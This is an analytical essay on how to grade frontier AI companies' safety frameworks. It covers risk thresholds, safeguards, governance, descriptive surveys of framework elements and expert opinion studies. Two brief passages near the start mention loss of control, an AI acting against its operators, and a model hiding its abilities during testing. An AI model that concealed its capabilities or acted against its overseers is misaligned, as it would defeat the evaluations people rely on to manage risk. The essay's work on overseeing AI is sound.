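# Rubrics for Grading the Quality of AI Safety Frameworks

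## What are AI safety frameworks, and why grade them?

An AI safety framework is a policy that sets out how an AI company will keep the catastrophic risks of its most capable models at an acceptable level. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks mainly address chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot bring it back under control.

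Neither "catastrophic" nor "acceptable" risk has a settled definition. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, but acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. US state bills use much lower thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and bills by the Washington think tank CSIS. There is no common standard for "acceptable" risk. Each company decides how much risk is too much, then judges its products by its own rules, which is a large part of why outsiders want to grade these frameworks.

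### The four parts

Most frameworks have four parts: risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. Alaga and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divide them this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, uses the same division with slightly different labels. To see how the parts fit together, suppose a company worries that its next model could help a person with little training to make a dangerous pathogen.

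In risk identification, the company works out how that could happen by writing a threat model, an account of the steps that lead from the model to the harm. Here, someone with a basic biology degree might ask the model for help, get the practical knowledge such a person usually lacks, and succeed in an attempt that would otherwise have failed in the laboratory. From this account, the company can tell which ability to worry about, in this case talking a beginner through experiments that tend to go wrong. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which its ordinary safeguards are no longer enough.

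Next, the company has to find out whether the model has reached the threshold. It can't do so by letting a beginner make a pathogen, so it uses a proxy, perhaps a set of questions about failed experiments, and decides that 60% correct answers will count as reaching the threshold. Stelling and colleagues call this kind of measurable proxy a key risk indicator. The 60% figure is partly a guess. Alaga and colleagues describe efforts to link test scores to what people could do in the real world as still nascent.

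Now suppose the model scores 64%. The framework then requires a specified safeguard before release, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens and stops 99 out of 100 attempts by hired testers to get that help. The 99% is a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the safeguard works. The core of a safety framework is the rule that if the test result crosses one threshold, the safeguard must meet another.

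Stelling and colleagues ask for much more than this pairing. The company should use risk modelling to show why a filter that good brings the risk back below its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. It should set the threshold with a safety margin, since abilities can appear unexpectedly. If the filter falls short of 99%, the company should halt development or deployment until it reaches that level. Their list of safeguards also includes security against theft of the model and monitoring of how people use it. Where these safeguards fall short, Stelling and colleagues want positive evidence that the system is safe, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting.

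Governance covers who runs the tests, who signs off on the result, who checks the people who sign off, and what outsiders are told. The framework's other three parts are worth very little if a product manager can release the model at 64% without the filter because a rival launched last week.

AI companies have reason to write these rules before they see a model's test results. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power learned their safety practices gradually, from accidents. Some harms from AI could be irreversible, so companies may not get a second chance to apply what they learn. Abilities may also improve faster than safeguards, and a model might hide what it can do during a test. A company under pressure from competitors will find it easier to keep to a rule it has already published than to create a strict one just before a launch.

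Real frameworks have contained rules much like the invented one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed them and the required safeguards were working. But if Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could.

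On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can, without human direction, find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold, and the company accepted that it needed stronger safeguards as a result.

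Sometimes the "if" is much less clear-cut. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that quotes the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Still, the company relied on a forecast rather than a test score, and outsiders have no simple way to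 check whether it made that forecast at the right time.

### From one company's policy to a legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. It also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a first version that it labelled a beta and "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

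That same month, at a summit in Seoul, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), promising to publish frameworks. Alaga and colleagues counted 13 signatories that did not yet have a framework and were due to produce one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. CSIS puts the total number of signatories at 20. When Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks in 2025, twelve companies had published one, so the promise had partly worked.

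Laws on frameworks came next. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and Illinois has since approved its own bill. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all nine require a safety framework.

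The companies' frameworks influenced legislators. GovAI describes them as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, and CSIS finds that the state bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored what industry already did. So a legal requirement to have a framework is not independent evidence that the usual kind of framework is good enough.

The documents change often, and a grade applies only to the version the grader read. Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy from September 2023 to May 2026. The largest change was version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, which the company describes as a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.0 introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which contain detailed safety goals, and "Risk Reports", which estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when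 the policy does not require it.

The current version appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July. Its main chapters cover recommendations for the whole industry, the roadmap, the risk reports and governance, and an appendix contains notes on the old AI Safety Levels. A grader who expects the four-part pattern will have to search for some of its parts.

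OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The last published version appears to be version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as having "sufficiently minimized" a risk. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had begun rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the critical cyber threshold. Two weeks later, when OpenAI decided that Astra had met that threshold, it was still working under the existing framework.

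Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a second document to meet legal requirements. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains Anthropic's voluntary description of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar arrangement on 28 May. Its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its official framework in California and as the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU Code.

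Giving a company a single grade is difficult because its more ambitious promises may be in the voluntary policy and its enforceable ones in the legal document. The grader has to either choose one document to read or read both and say which one each promise came from.

### The case for grading

Alaga and colleagues give four main reasons to grade frameworks. The simplest is that grading finds faults, which companies can then fix. Early frameworks are bound to have serious gaps because nobody yet knows how to keep the risks of future AI systems acceptable with high confidence. They compare grading to peer review in science. Stelling and colleagues take the idea furthest in practice. For each company and each of their 65 criteria, they give a score, the passage it is based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

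Grades might also encourage companies to improve their frameworks. Many AI companies want a reputation for responsibility, and a poor public grade, or a rival's better one, could push them to do more. Alaga and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", particularly if the grades are public and people see the grading as legitimate. This was a prediction when they made it in 2024, with no record of graded frameworks to test it on. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also argue that once one company has published detailed capability thresholds, another can hardly claim that publishing them is impractical.

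The reason for grading frameworks that has held up best is that regulators need to be able to judge them. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues could say only that governments might one day require frameworks and that officials should start learning this skill. They argued that officials would need it under either of two styles of regulation. If the rules prescribe a specific framework, the regulator has to check that the company's version matches it. If the rules only set a goal, such as keeping risk acceptable, the regulator has to decide whether the framework achieves it, which is much harder. Two years later, several jurisdictions require frameworks and need people who can make these judgements.

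Grades also help the public. Most people can't tell a strong framework from a weak one that uses the same vocabulary, and a company may claim that its framework is better than it is, which Alaga and colleagues call "safety washing". An independent grade gives journalists and voters something to judge by besides the company's own account. Stelling and colleagues say grades are also useful to investors and to businesses that build products on AI models, since both take on some of the risk.

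### What a grade covers

Grading a framework is narrower than rating a company's safety work as a whole. The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, uses 33 indicators across six domains, and the website AI Lab Watch also covers practices well beyond the framework. Stelling and colleagues assess only the framework, so they can examine it in far more detail. But this means they grade only what a company wrote down. They give no credit for good work that the document leaves out, and they give credit for promises whether or not the company keeps them.

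A company's practice can differ from its written framework. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months in the next version of the policy. Someone who graded only the text of the first version would have given credit for the three-month rule and could not have known about the missing techniques.

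The GovAI rubric includes how likely a company is to comply with its framework, which a grader can't judge from the text alone.

Checking legal compliance is another separate task. A regulator asks whether the company has published what the law requires and whether it has followed what it published. The second question is hard to answer because, as Stelling and colleagues note of SB 53, it remains unclear what would count as violating one's own framework. The law also gives developers a lot of freedom in how they manage risk, so a company could comply by writing a modest framework and following it fully, and a grader could still reasonably give that framework a poor mark.

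## How does grading a framework differ from describing what it contains?

A description of a framework records which provisions it contains, while a grade compares those provisions with a standard that somebody has to choose. According to Stelling and colleagues, METR (a research organisation), the UK's AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) have described the common elements of frameworks without scoring them. Readers can easily mistake these lists of common elements for lists of what a good framework needs.

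### What the three organisations collected

METR says it introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. The first edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covered three frameworks, and the latest (9 December 2025) covers twelve. For each of nine elements, METR lists the companies whose frameworks contain it, reprints relevant passages, and adds related text from the EU Code and SB 53.

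| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Model weight security (protecting the model from theft) | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations (preventing misuse of a released model) | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
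| Capability elicitation (testing in ways that bring out a model's full ability) | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Evaluation frequency (when and how often to test) | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability (oversight of how the company carries out the policy) | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

METR worked from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so part of the table describes a document that is no longer in force.

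METR calls its report "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says it does not represent METR's recommendations. It also warns readers not to assume that a company is breaking the law if its framework lacks something a law requires. METR may have missed a passage, the law may not apply to the company, or the company may keep a separate compliance document. METR published its views on what frameworks should contain in separate work, where Alaga and colleagues note that it recommended five main components.

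The UK study, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), has a broader scope. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson summarise what companies, governments and researchers think about how to write an effective framework, and sort the practices into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. They present the paper as an overview and a starting point for discussion because frameworks are new and changing fast. There were also few frameworks to score when it came out in February 2025. Companies announced more than half of the twelve or so existing frameworks during that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of AI risks.

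The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* names five components of a safety framework: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. The Forum drew them from the Seoul Commitments, its member firms' published frameworks and expert advice, and calls the result "a preliminary consensus among member firms". The brief doesn't score frameworks or explain why not, but its purpose was to help firms write them, and scoring them would have meant an industry body judging its own members.

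### How twelve out of twelve can also be 20%

METR finds accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give the same twelve companies a median score of 20% on risk governance, and scores range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. The two results are compatible, although they appear to conflict.

METR counts a framework as having accountability if it states an intention to set up oversight that will encourage the company to carry out its policy properly. Cohere counts towards the twelve because its framework has such a provision. In one of the passages METR reprints, the chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final say on whether a product is safe to release. For the same arrangement, Stelling and colleagues give Cohere 25% for having something like a risk officer. They give it 0% each for internal audit and for reporting risks to senior management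 and the board.

Their scale gives 0% to a practice that the framework does not mention, 10% to a bare acknowledgement, and 25% to a partial treatment with few details. They also mark down wording such as "we may consider". A company whose framework mentioned every governance practice only in passing would score about 10%, but METR would still count it among its twelve companies.

Part of the gap comes from how broad the categories are, not from grading. METR treats accountability as a single element, whereas Stelling and colleagues divide governance into six groups of criteria, including one on audit. Seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit, which means they don't mention it. If METR had given internal audit its own row, at most five companies could have been counted as covering it. A purely descriptive table with narrower rows would therefore have shown much of the same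 weakness.

The same thing happens with testing schedules. METR finds provisions on when or how often to test in nine frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues give seven companies 10% or less on evaluation frequency, so at least four of METR's nine must have scored 10% or less. METR counts both Naver and Amazon among the nine. Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if a system's performance has increased sixfold, and scores 90%. Amazon says it tests "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before deployment.

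Provisions under the same heading can also do different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks with similar approaches differ in how they define levels of risk, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and whether their responses include deleting a model or just pausing its development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that in cybersecurity, OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect from it. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, though METR correctly records both companies as having thresholds.

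The 20% depends on Stelling and colleagues' choice of criteria, which they call an "aspirational benchmark" and drew from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Someone who thinks AI companies don't need internal auditors can reject the 20%, but would still have to accept METR's count of twelve out of twelve.

The grade also resembles a count, because Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise or independence. Their 20% is therefore a stricter count of promises, and it doesn't measure how well the companies' governance works.

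### Is what most companies do a good standard?

In a later report on frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum notes that twelve major developers have published one, "demonstrating a growing industry consensus on responsible development practices". The number of published frameworks does not show that the practices in them are responsible. To conclude that, we would need some reason to think that common provisions are good ones.

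One possible reason is that common practice shows what is feasible, although one company's practice would be enough to show that. It's also easier to show that a company can promise something than that it can do it. Eleven of the twelve frameworks contain provisions on model weight security, yet the update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had followed through least in this area. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the accompanying safety documentation, although its framework promised to share test results.

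Agreement among twelve companies would be stronger evidence that an idea is good if they had reached their conclusions separately. All twelve signed the Seoul Commitments, which include setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and METR had been promoting frameworks since before the Seoul summit. The resulting documents would probably have similar headings even if nobody had checked whether the provisions under them reduce risk.

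A list of common practices also can't contain anything that no company does. Stelling and colleagues give all twelve companies 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so counting existing provisions would not show that a framework ought to include this commitment. Similarly, the Forum's brief says frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but says only that increasingly autonomous systems may emerge as a further risk, because there was no broad consensus on additional risks. METR now lists automated AI research among the three threat models that appear most often in frameworks, but any danger it poses does not depend on companies agreeing about it.

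The most serious problem is that a standard based on common practice falls when common practice gets weaker. In August 2024, METR found capability thresholds in every framework it studied. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that all existing frameworks committed companies to take action, such as restricting development and deployment, if their safeguards fell short. A standard that required whatever every framework contained would have included both provisions. By December 2025, only three of METR's nine elements still appeared in every framework, and neither thresholds nor halting conditions were among them. This could happen without any company withdrawing a promise, because newcomers had published frameworks with less in them.

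Companies also sometimes drop provisions. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said that a model able to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but left the exact threshold for later. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 dropped the category without settling the threshold, although Anthropic kept testing for these abilities. They argue that when one company adopts weaker or less checkable thresholds, its competitors come under pressure to match it. Stelling and colleagues point out that several frameworks judge a model's risk relative to competitors' models. If a grader also used the industry's typical framework as the standard, all the frameworks could get worse together and every company would keep its score.

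Using the best existing practice as the standard, instead of the most common one, partly fixes this. The EU Code, for instance, requires signatories to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", and on a natural reading, many weak newcomers would not lower that bar. Stelling and colleagues also calculate a peer ceiling, the score a company would get by adopting, on every criterion, the best provision found in any company's framework. Weak newcomers would not lower that ceiling either, but it would fall if the only company with a strong provision on some point deleted it.

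The solution is to base the standard on harm. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's counts and try to work out minimum thresholds that every company should share. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they multiply the number of attacks expected in a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm a successful attack would do. They calculate this total with and without AI, and the difference is the extra harm to limit. The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on what companies currently promise.

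It needs numbers that nobody has. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues supply many of the values themselves and say that these are illustrative. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too thin to support any minimum threshold. That leaves a large gap, which people understandably fill by looking at what companies already do.

### In defence of describing

The best argument for descriptive studies is that the field is young. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which predates nearly all of the frameworks, offered "promising ideas" while practice was still evolving. A company with no framework could use such a list straight away, without waiting for anyone to prove which ideas work. A low grade would have been less useful to it, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural at this stage.

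Descriptions are also easier to agree on than grades. If a company disputes METR's count, both sides can read the passage that METR reprints without first settling how much risk is acceptable. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable graders could disagree about whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of the technology company G42, which came second on governance with 38%. They disclose this and publish their reasoning, so readers can check for favouritism, but a simple count leaves less room for it.

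Describing a framework also takes judgment, though less than grading it does. The Forum lists five components, METR lists nine elements, and Buhl and colleagues list three areas, although all of them were looking at much the same kind of document. Whoever draws up the list decides whether internal audit gets its own row or is included under "accountability", and such choices can make the companies look very different.

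### How lists turn into norms

Some descriptions become standards within the same document. The Frontier Model Forum's brief introduces five components as things that frameworks "include". A few lines later, it says frameworks "should" define clear thresholds and explain how the company will test for them. But frameworks only "may list" the company's internal compliance commitments, if this is feasible and other documents don't already cover them. A firm that used the brief as a guide would learn that thresholds are expected and that compliance measures are closer to optional. The Forum members' consensus, including its weak spots, thus became advice to other firms.

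In August 2025, METR (2025) published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, with example language and blanks to fill in. METR drew mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on *Common Elements*, and placed the text in the public domain. It says the sample does not necessarily represent its idea of an ideal framework. Still, if companies copy the sample, the next count of common elements will rise partly because of METR's own template.

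The law has since made several of the common elements compulsory. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches thresholds, third-party assessment, internal governance and updates, all of which have counterparts in METR's list. For companies under such laws, the presence of these elements will soon show little more than legal compliance. A grader who wants to tell their frameworks apart will need to go beyond checking which provisions exist and use criteria for how good each one is.

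## Can expert agreement supply the criteria?

One way to find criteria for a good framework is to ask experts what companies should do. GovAI did this in spring 2023, more than four months before Anthropic published the first framework. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports that the experts agreed with nearly all of the 50 practices listed. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to promote those practices, but less useful for deciding which ones matter most.

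### The 2023 survey

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts, and 51 answered. They chose people who knew about the safety and governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Twenty-five respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the rest came from universities, think tanks and non-profits. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind.

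The survey had 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, 30 of them compulsory. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (-2) to "strongly agree" (2), or chose "I don't know". A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 4.5% of all 2,285 ratings indicated disagreement.

Five practices had the highest average scores, and 98% of respondents agreed with each of them:

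- assessing risks before deployment (1.9)
- testing for dangerous capabilities (1.9)
- commissioning third-party audits of models (1.8)
- restricting how people can use powerful models (1.8)
- hiring outside "red teams" to look for weaknesses (1.8)

The lowest average was for notifying other AI companies before deploying a powerful model (0.4). The next lowest were for not deploying models much more capable than any existing ones (0.6), letting researchers from rival companies scrutinise a model before deployment (0.7), and notifying affected parties or a state actor (0.9 each). Even these averages are positive, and only 16.2% of respondents disagreed with the most disputed practice, avoiding big jumps in capability.

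Company staff agreed with the statements more strongly than outsiders did, averaging 1.54 across all of them, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Both gaps are statistically significant, but the groups were small, with 25, 13 and 13 people respectively. Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences on individual practices, although some of the gaps are suggestive. Company staff gave 1.4 to pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, while everyone else gave it 1.9. Company staff gave 0.5 to notifying a state actor before deployment, while academics gave it 1.5.

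These opinions date from before any company had a safety framework, and the list of statements reflects that. None of them covers a framework's central rule, which pairs a capability threshold with a required safeguard. The statement about pausing comes closest, but it leaves open what counts as "sufficiently dangerous" and who decides.

### Do the same practices keep coming out on top?

Expert agreement can mostly supply the criteria. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a wider range of experts about 27 measures. Of the 303 people invited, 76 completed the survey, including specialists in critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination as well as AI safety. Respondents said whether each measure would reduce four kinds of risk named in the EU's AI Act, then picked the ten measures they thought would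 work best together.

Uuk and colleagues identified eight measures that scored well on both questions. The table lists them beside the closest statements from 2023, though the wording differs and the two scales aren't comparable.

| Measure in 2024 | Agreed it would reduce risk (range over four risk areas) | Nearest statement in 2023 (average, -2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Report safety incidents (1.7) |
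| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | The same (1.9) |
| Third-party model audits before deployment | 62–87% | The same (1.8) |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | Not on the list |
| Outside assessment of how the company tests | 63–83% | External red teams (1.8) |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a chief risk officer and internal audit | 59–79% | Chief risk officer (1.4), internal audit (1.3) |
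| Intolerable-risk thresholds set by a third party | 51–78% | Pause if dangerous capabilities appear (1.6) |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Monitor systems and their uses (1.7) |

Risk assessments and third-party audits ranked near the top in both surveys, even though the samples were very different. About half of the 2023 respondents worked at AI companies, while only 7.9% of the 2024 respondents worked in industry, so the result is less likely to depend on one group's interests. But the surveys aren't fully independent, because Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures. This overlap limits which practices can rank highly, though it doesn't determine the ranking.

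Whistleblower protection shows how much this matters. It wasn't among the 50 statements in 2023, and it appears in the results only because one respondent suggested it as a missing practice. When Uuk and colleagues included it in their list, it was one of the measures experts chose most often. Here, asking experts adds to the descriptive studies, because counting how often documents mention a practice would also have missed whistleblower protection. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a review of 13 documents that propose ways to reduce AI risk, found testing and auditing in 12 of them, while whistleblower reporting and protection made up less than 1% of the measures.

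The 2024 survey result on thresholds supports current frameworks less than it may appear to. The experts were judging thresholds set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards body, that would trigger an immediate halt. In most frameworks, the company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. A rubric that cites the survey in support of thresholds should therefore give little credit for those that companies set and judge themselves.

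More recent surveys have covered different questions. *Expert Survey* (2025) covered priorities for research on AI reliability and security, and its respondents favoured work on evaluating, monitoring and forecasting dangerous capabilities. That fits the earlier enthusiasm for testing, but it concerns where to spend research money. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 risks and who should deal with them. The experts assigned the most responsibility to AI developers and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators, but they didn't rank company practices.

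In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even in a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations" in place. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures are averages of people's beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. But they show that experts can think safeguards help and still expect a great deal of risk to remain. A framework could therefore contain every practice that experts recommend and be inadequate in those same experts' judgment.

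### How the survey entered the rubrics

Stelling and colleagues say that many of their 65 criteria include practices that had broad support in the 2023 survey. But the criteria come from a separate proposal by Campos and colleagues (2025), so the survey supports them but is not their source.

Expert agreement gives the criteria only weak support, because a majority of the experts supported 49 of the 50 practices. Anyone who wrote 65 sensible criteria for AI companies would have found it hard to avoid practices with broad support. If experts had rejected half the list, overlap with the other half would be much stronger evidence for the criteria.

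The survey is also little help in setting weights. Stelling and colleagues make governance a quarter of a company's total score. In the survey, having an internal audit team ranked 36th out of 50, and adopting a company-wide system of risk management ranked 44th, with a quarter of respondents answering "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues suspect that many didn't know what the term meant. These rankings don't support giving governance that much weight, but they don't show that the weight is too high either, since experts may have underrated what they didn't understand.

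The GovAI rubric uses expert opinion differently. One of its indicators is whether relevant experts find it credible that a particular framework would keep risks acceptable. This is a much better question for a grader than whether audits are a good idea in general, but it can't be answered from the 2023 survey. Alaga and colleagues mention the survey only in a footnote, as a sign that experts in this field can agree. Two of the three, Schuett and Anderljung, helped run the survey, and they still treat expert consensus as weak evidence that a framework is effective, partly because experts may be biased.

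### Why agreement is weak evidence

The usual complaint about the survey is about who answered it. Schuett and colleagues admit that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and that people with a record in AGI safety dominated the invitation list. They suggest that future surveys include safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power. *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* summarises two reviews that The Unjournal commissioned. One reviewer asks whether respondents came disproportionately from people "already aligned with AGI safety priorities". Both reviewers still rated the paper highly.

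This is a fair worry, but how much it matters depends on the question. People who take catastrophic risk seriously are the natural ones to ask how to reduce it. They are less reliable on whether a practice's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and a sceptic would have more to contribute on that question.

The choice of statements may be a bigger problem than the choice of people. Schuett and colleagues drew some statements from what AI companies already did or planned to do. The second reviewer points out that company staff who agreed with these statements were agreeing with their own companies' practices. This could explain why they agreed more strongly than the academics, although they may also just know the technology better.

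Agreeing also took very little effort. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per rating. Respondents didn't have to say what a company should give up to pay for an audit, or whether it should delay a launch by three months to finish one. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording increased agreement. They call this "a feature, not a bug", since broad support gives others something to build on. That's reasonable for starting a discussion about best practices, but a grader needs the details that the wording left out.

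Uuk and colleagues let respondents select at most ten measures, which forced some choices. Almost two-thirds chose third-party audits, a result that is more informative than a near-unanimous "agree". But the survey did not list what the measures would cost, and Uuk and colleagues warn that experts can agree that a measure would reduce risk without endorsing its adoption. They also asked respondents to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and a capable regulator supervised them. They acknowledge that these ideal conditions may have made the measures look more effective than they would be in practice.

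A framework doesn't necessarily deserve a high mark for promising to report incidents, even though incident reporting is the measure the 2024 experts supported most widely. They may well be right that good incident reporting would help a lot. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), mandatory reporting is concentrated in the EU, and current reporting practices have structural limits that make them less useful for reducing risk. Reports need clearer links to specific corrective measures.

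Audits raise the same problem. Experts in both surveys wanted them, but some of Uuk and colleagues' respondents noted that standard methods were lacking and that auditors must be independent and competent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), public reports on audits vary widely in substance and style, and company documents often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods. A company that gave an independent team weeks of access and one that paid a consultant to look over its test results could both cite the 98% support for audits.

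A survey of what companies should do also cannot establish what they are doing. Schuett and colleagues concluded that companies needed to improve their risk management, especially its governance. According to a comment in The Unjournal's evaluation, it is hard to see how the results support that conclusion. This objection is a little harsh, because Schuett and colleagues had also looked for public evidence of risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams, and found none. But they found the gap through that search, not through the survey.

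### The case for asking experts anyway

The main argument for using expert judgment is that there is often nothing better. For example, nobody can compare the rate of AI-enabled pandemics at companies with and without internal auditors, and nobody should want to wait for pandemics to provide the data. Saeri and colleagues argue that structured expert surveys suit AI risk because data are limited and the field changes quickly. They use a Delphi study, in which experts give reasons for their ratings, read one another's anonymous reasons and can then change their minds. This removes some disagreements caused by misread definitions and makes experts less likely to keep a hasty "agree".

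Expert judgments are worth checking against data where data exist. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares publicly reported incidents with a ranking, voted on by practitioners, of security risks in products built on language models. The two agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the margin of error included zero. The practitioners could still be right, because public records contain only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported. But the weak agreement means that a ranking shouldn't be trusted just because experts produced it.

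Alaga and colleagues seem right to count expert opinion as evidence that a framework would work, but to rank it below empirical evidence such as controlled experiments and relevant case studies. They also accept that empirical evidence often won't exist yet, and that findings from other industries may not carry over to AI. A grader should therefore rely on experts much more for some questions than for others. A company can test whether a filter stops attempts to get help with a pathogen, and a good test should outweigh any number of favourable opinions. It is much harder to test whether a board committee would stand up to a chief executive during a race with a competitor, so informed opinion counts for more there.

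Surveys are most useful to a rubric writer as a check on what to include. If experts from different backgrounds keep choosing audits and risk assessments, the writer needs a good reason to omit them. Low scores and "I don't know" answers also help by showing which criteria need a justification other than expert agreement.

But a survey can't measure support for an option it doesn't offer. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. None of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey included this option, so even near-unanimous agreement with them doesn't show whether experts would have preferred it.

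## How have government documents been used as grading standards?

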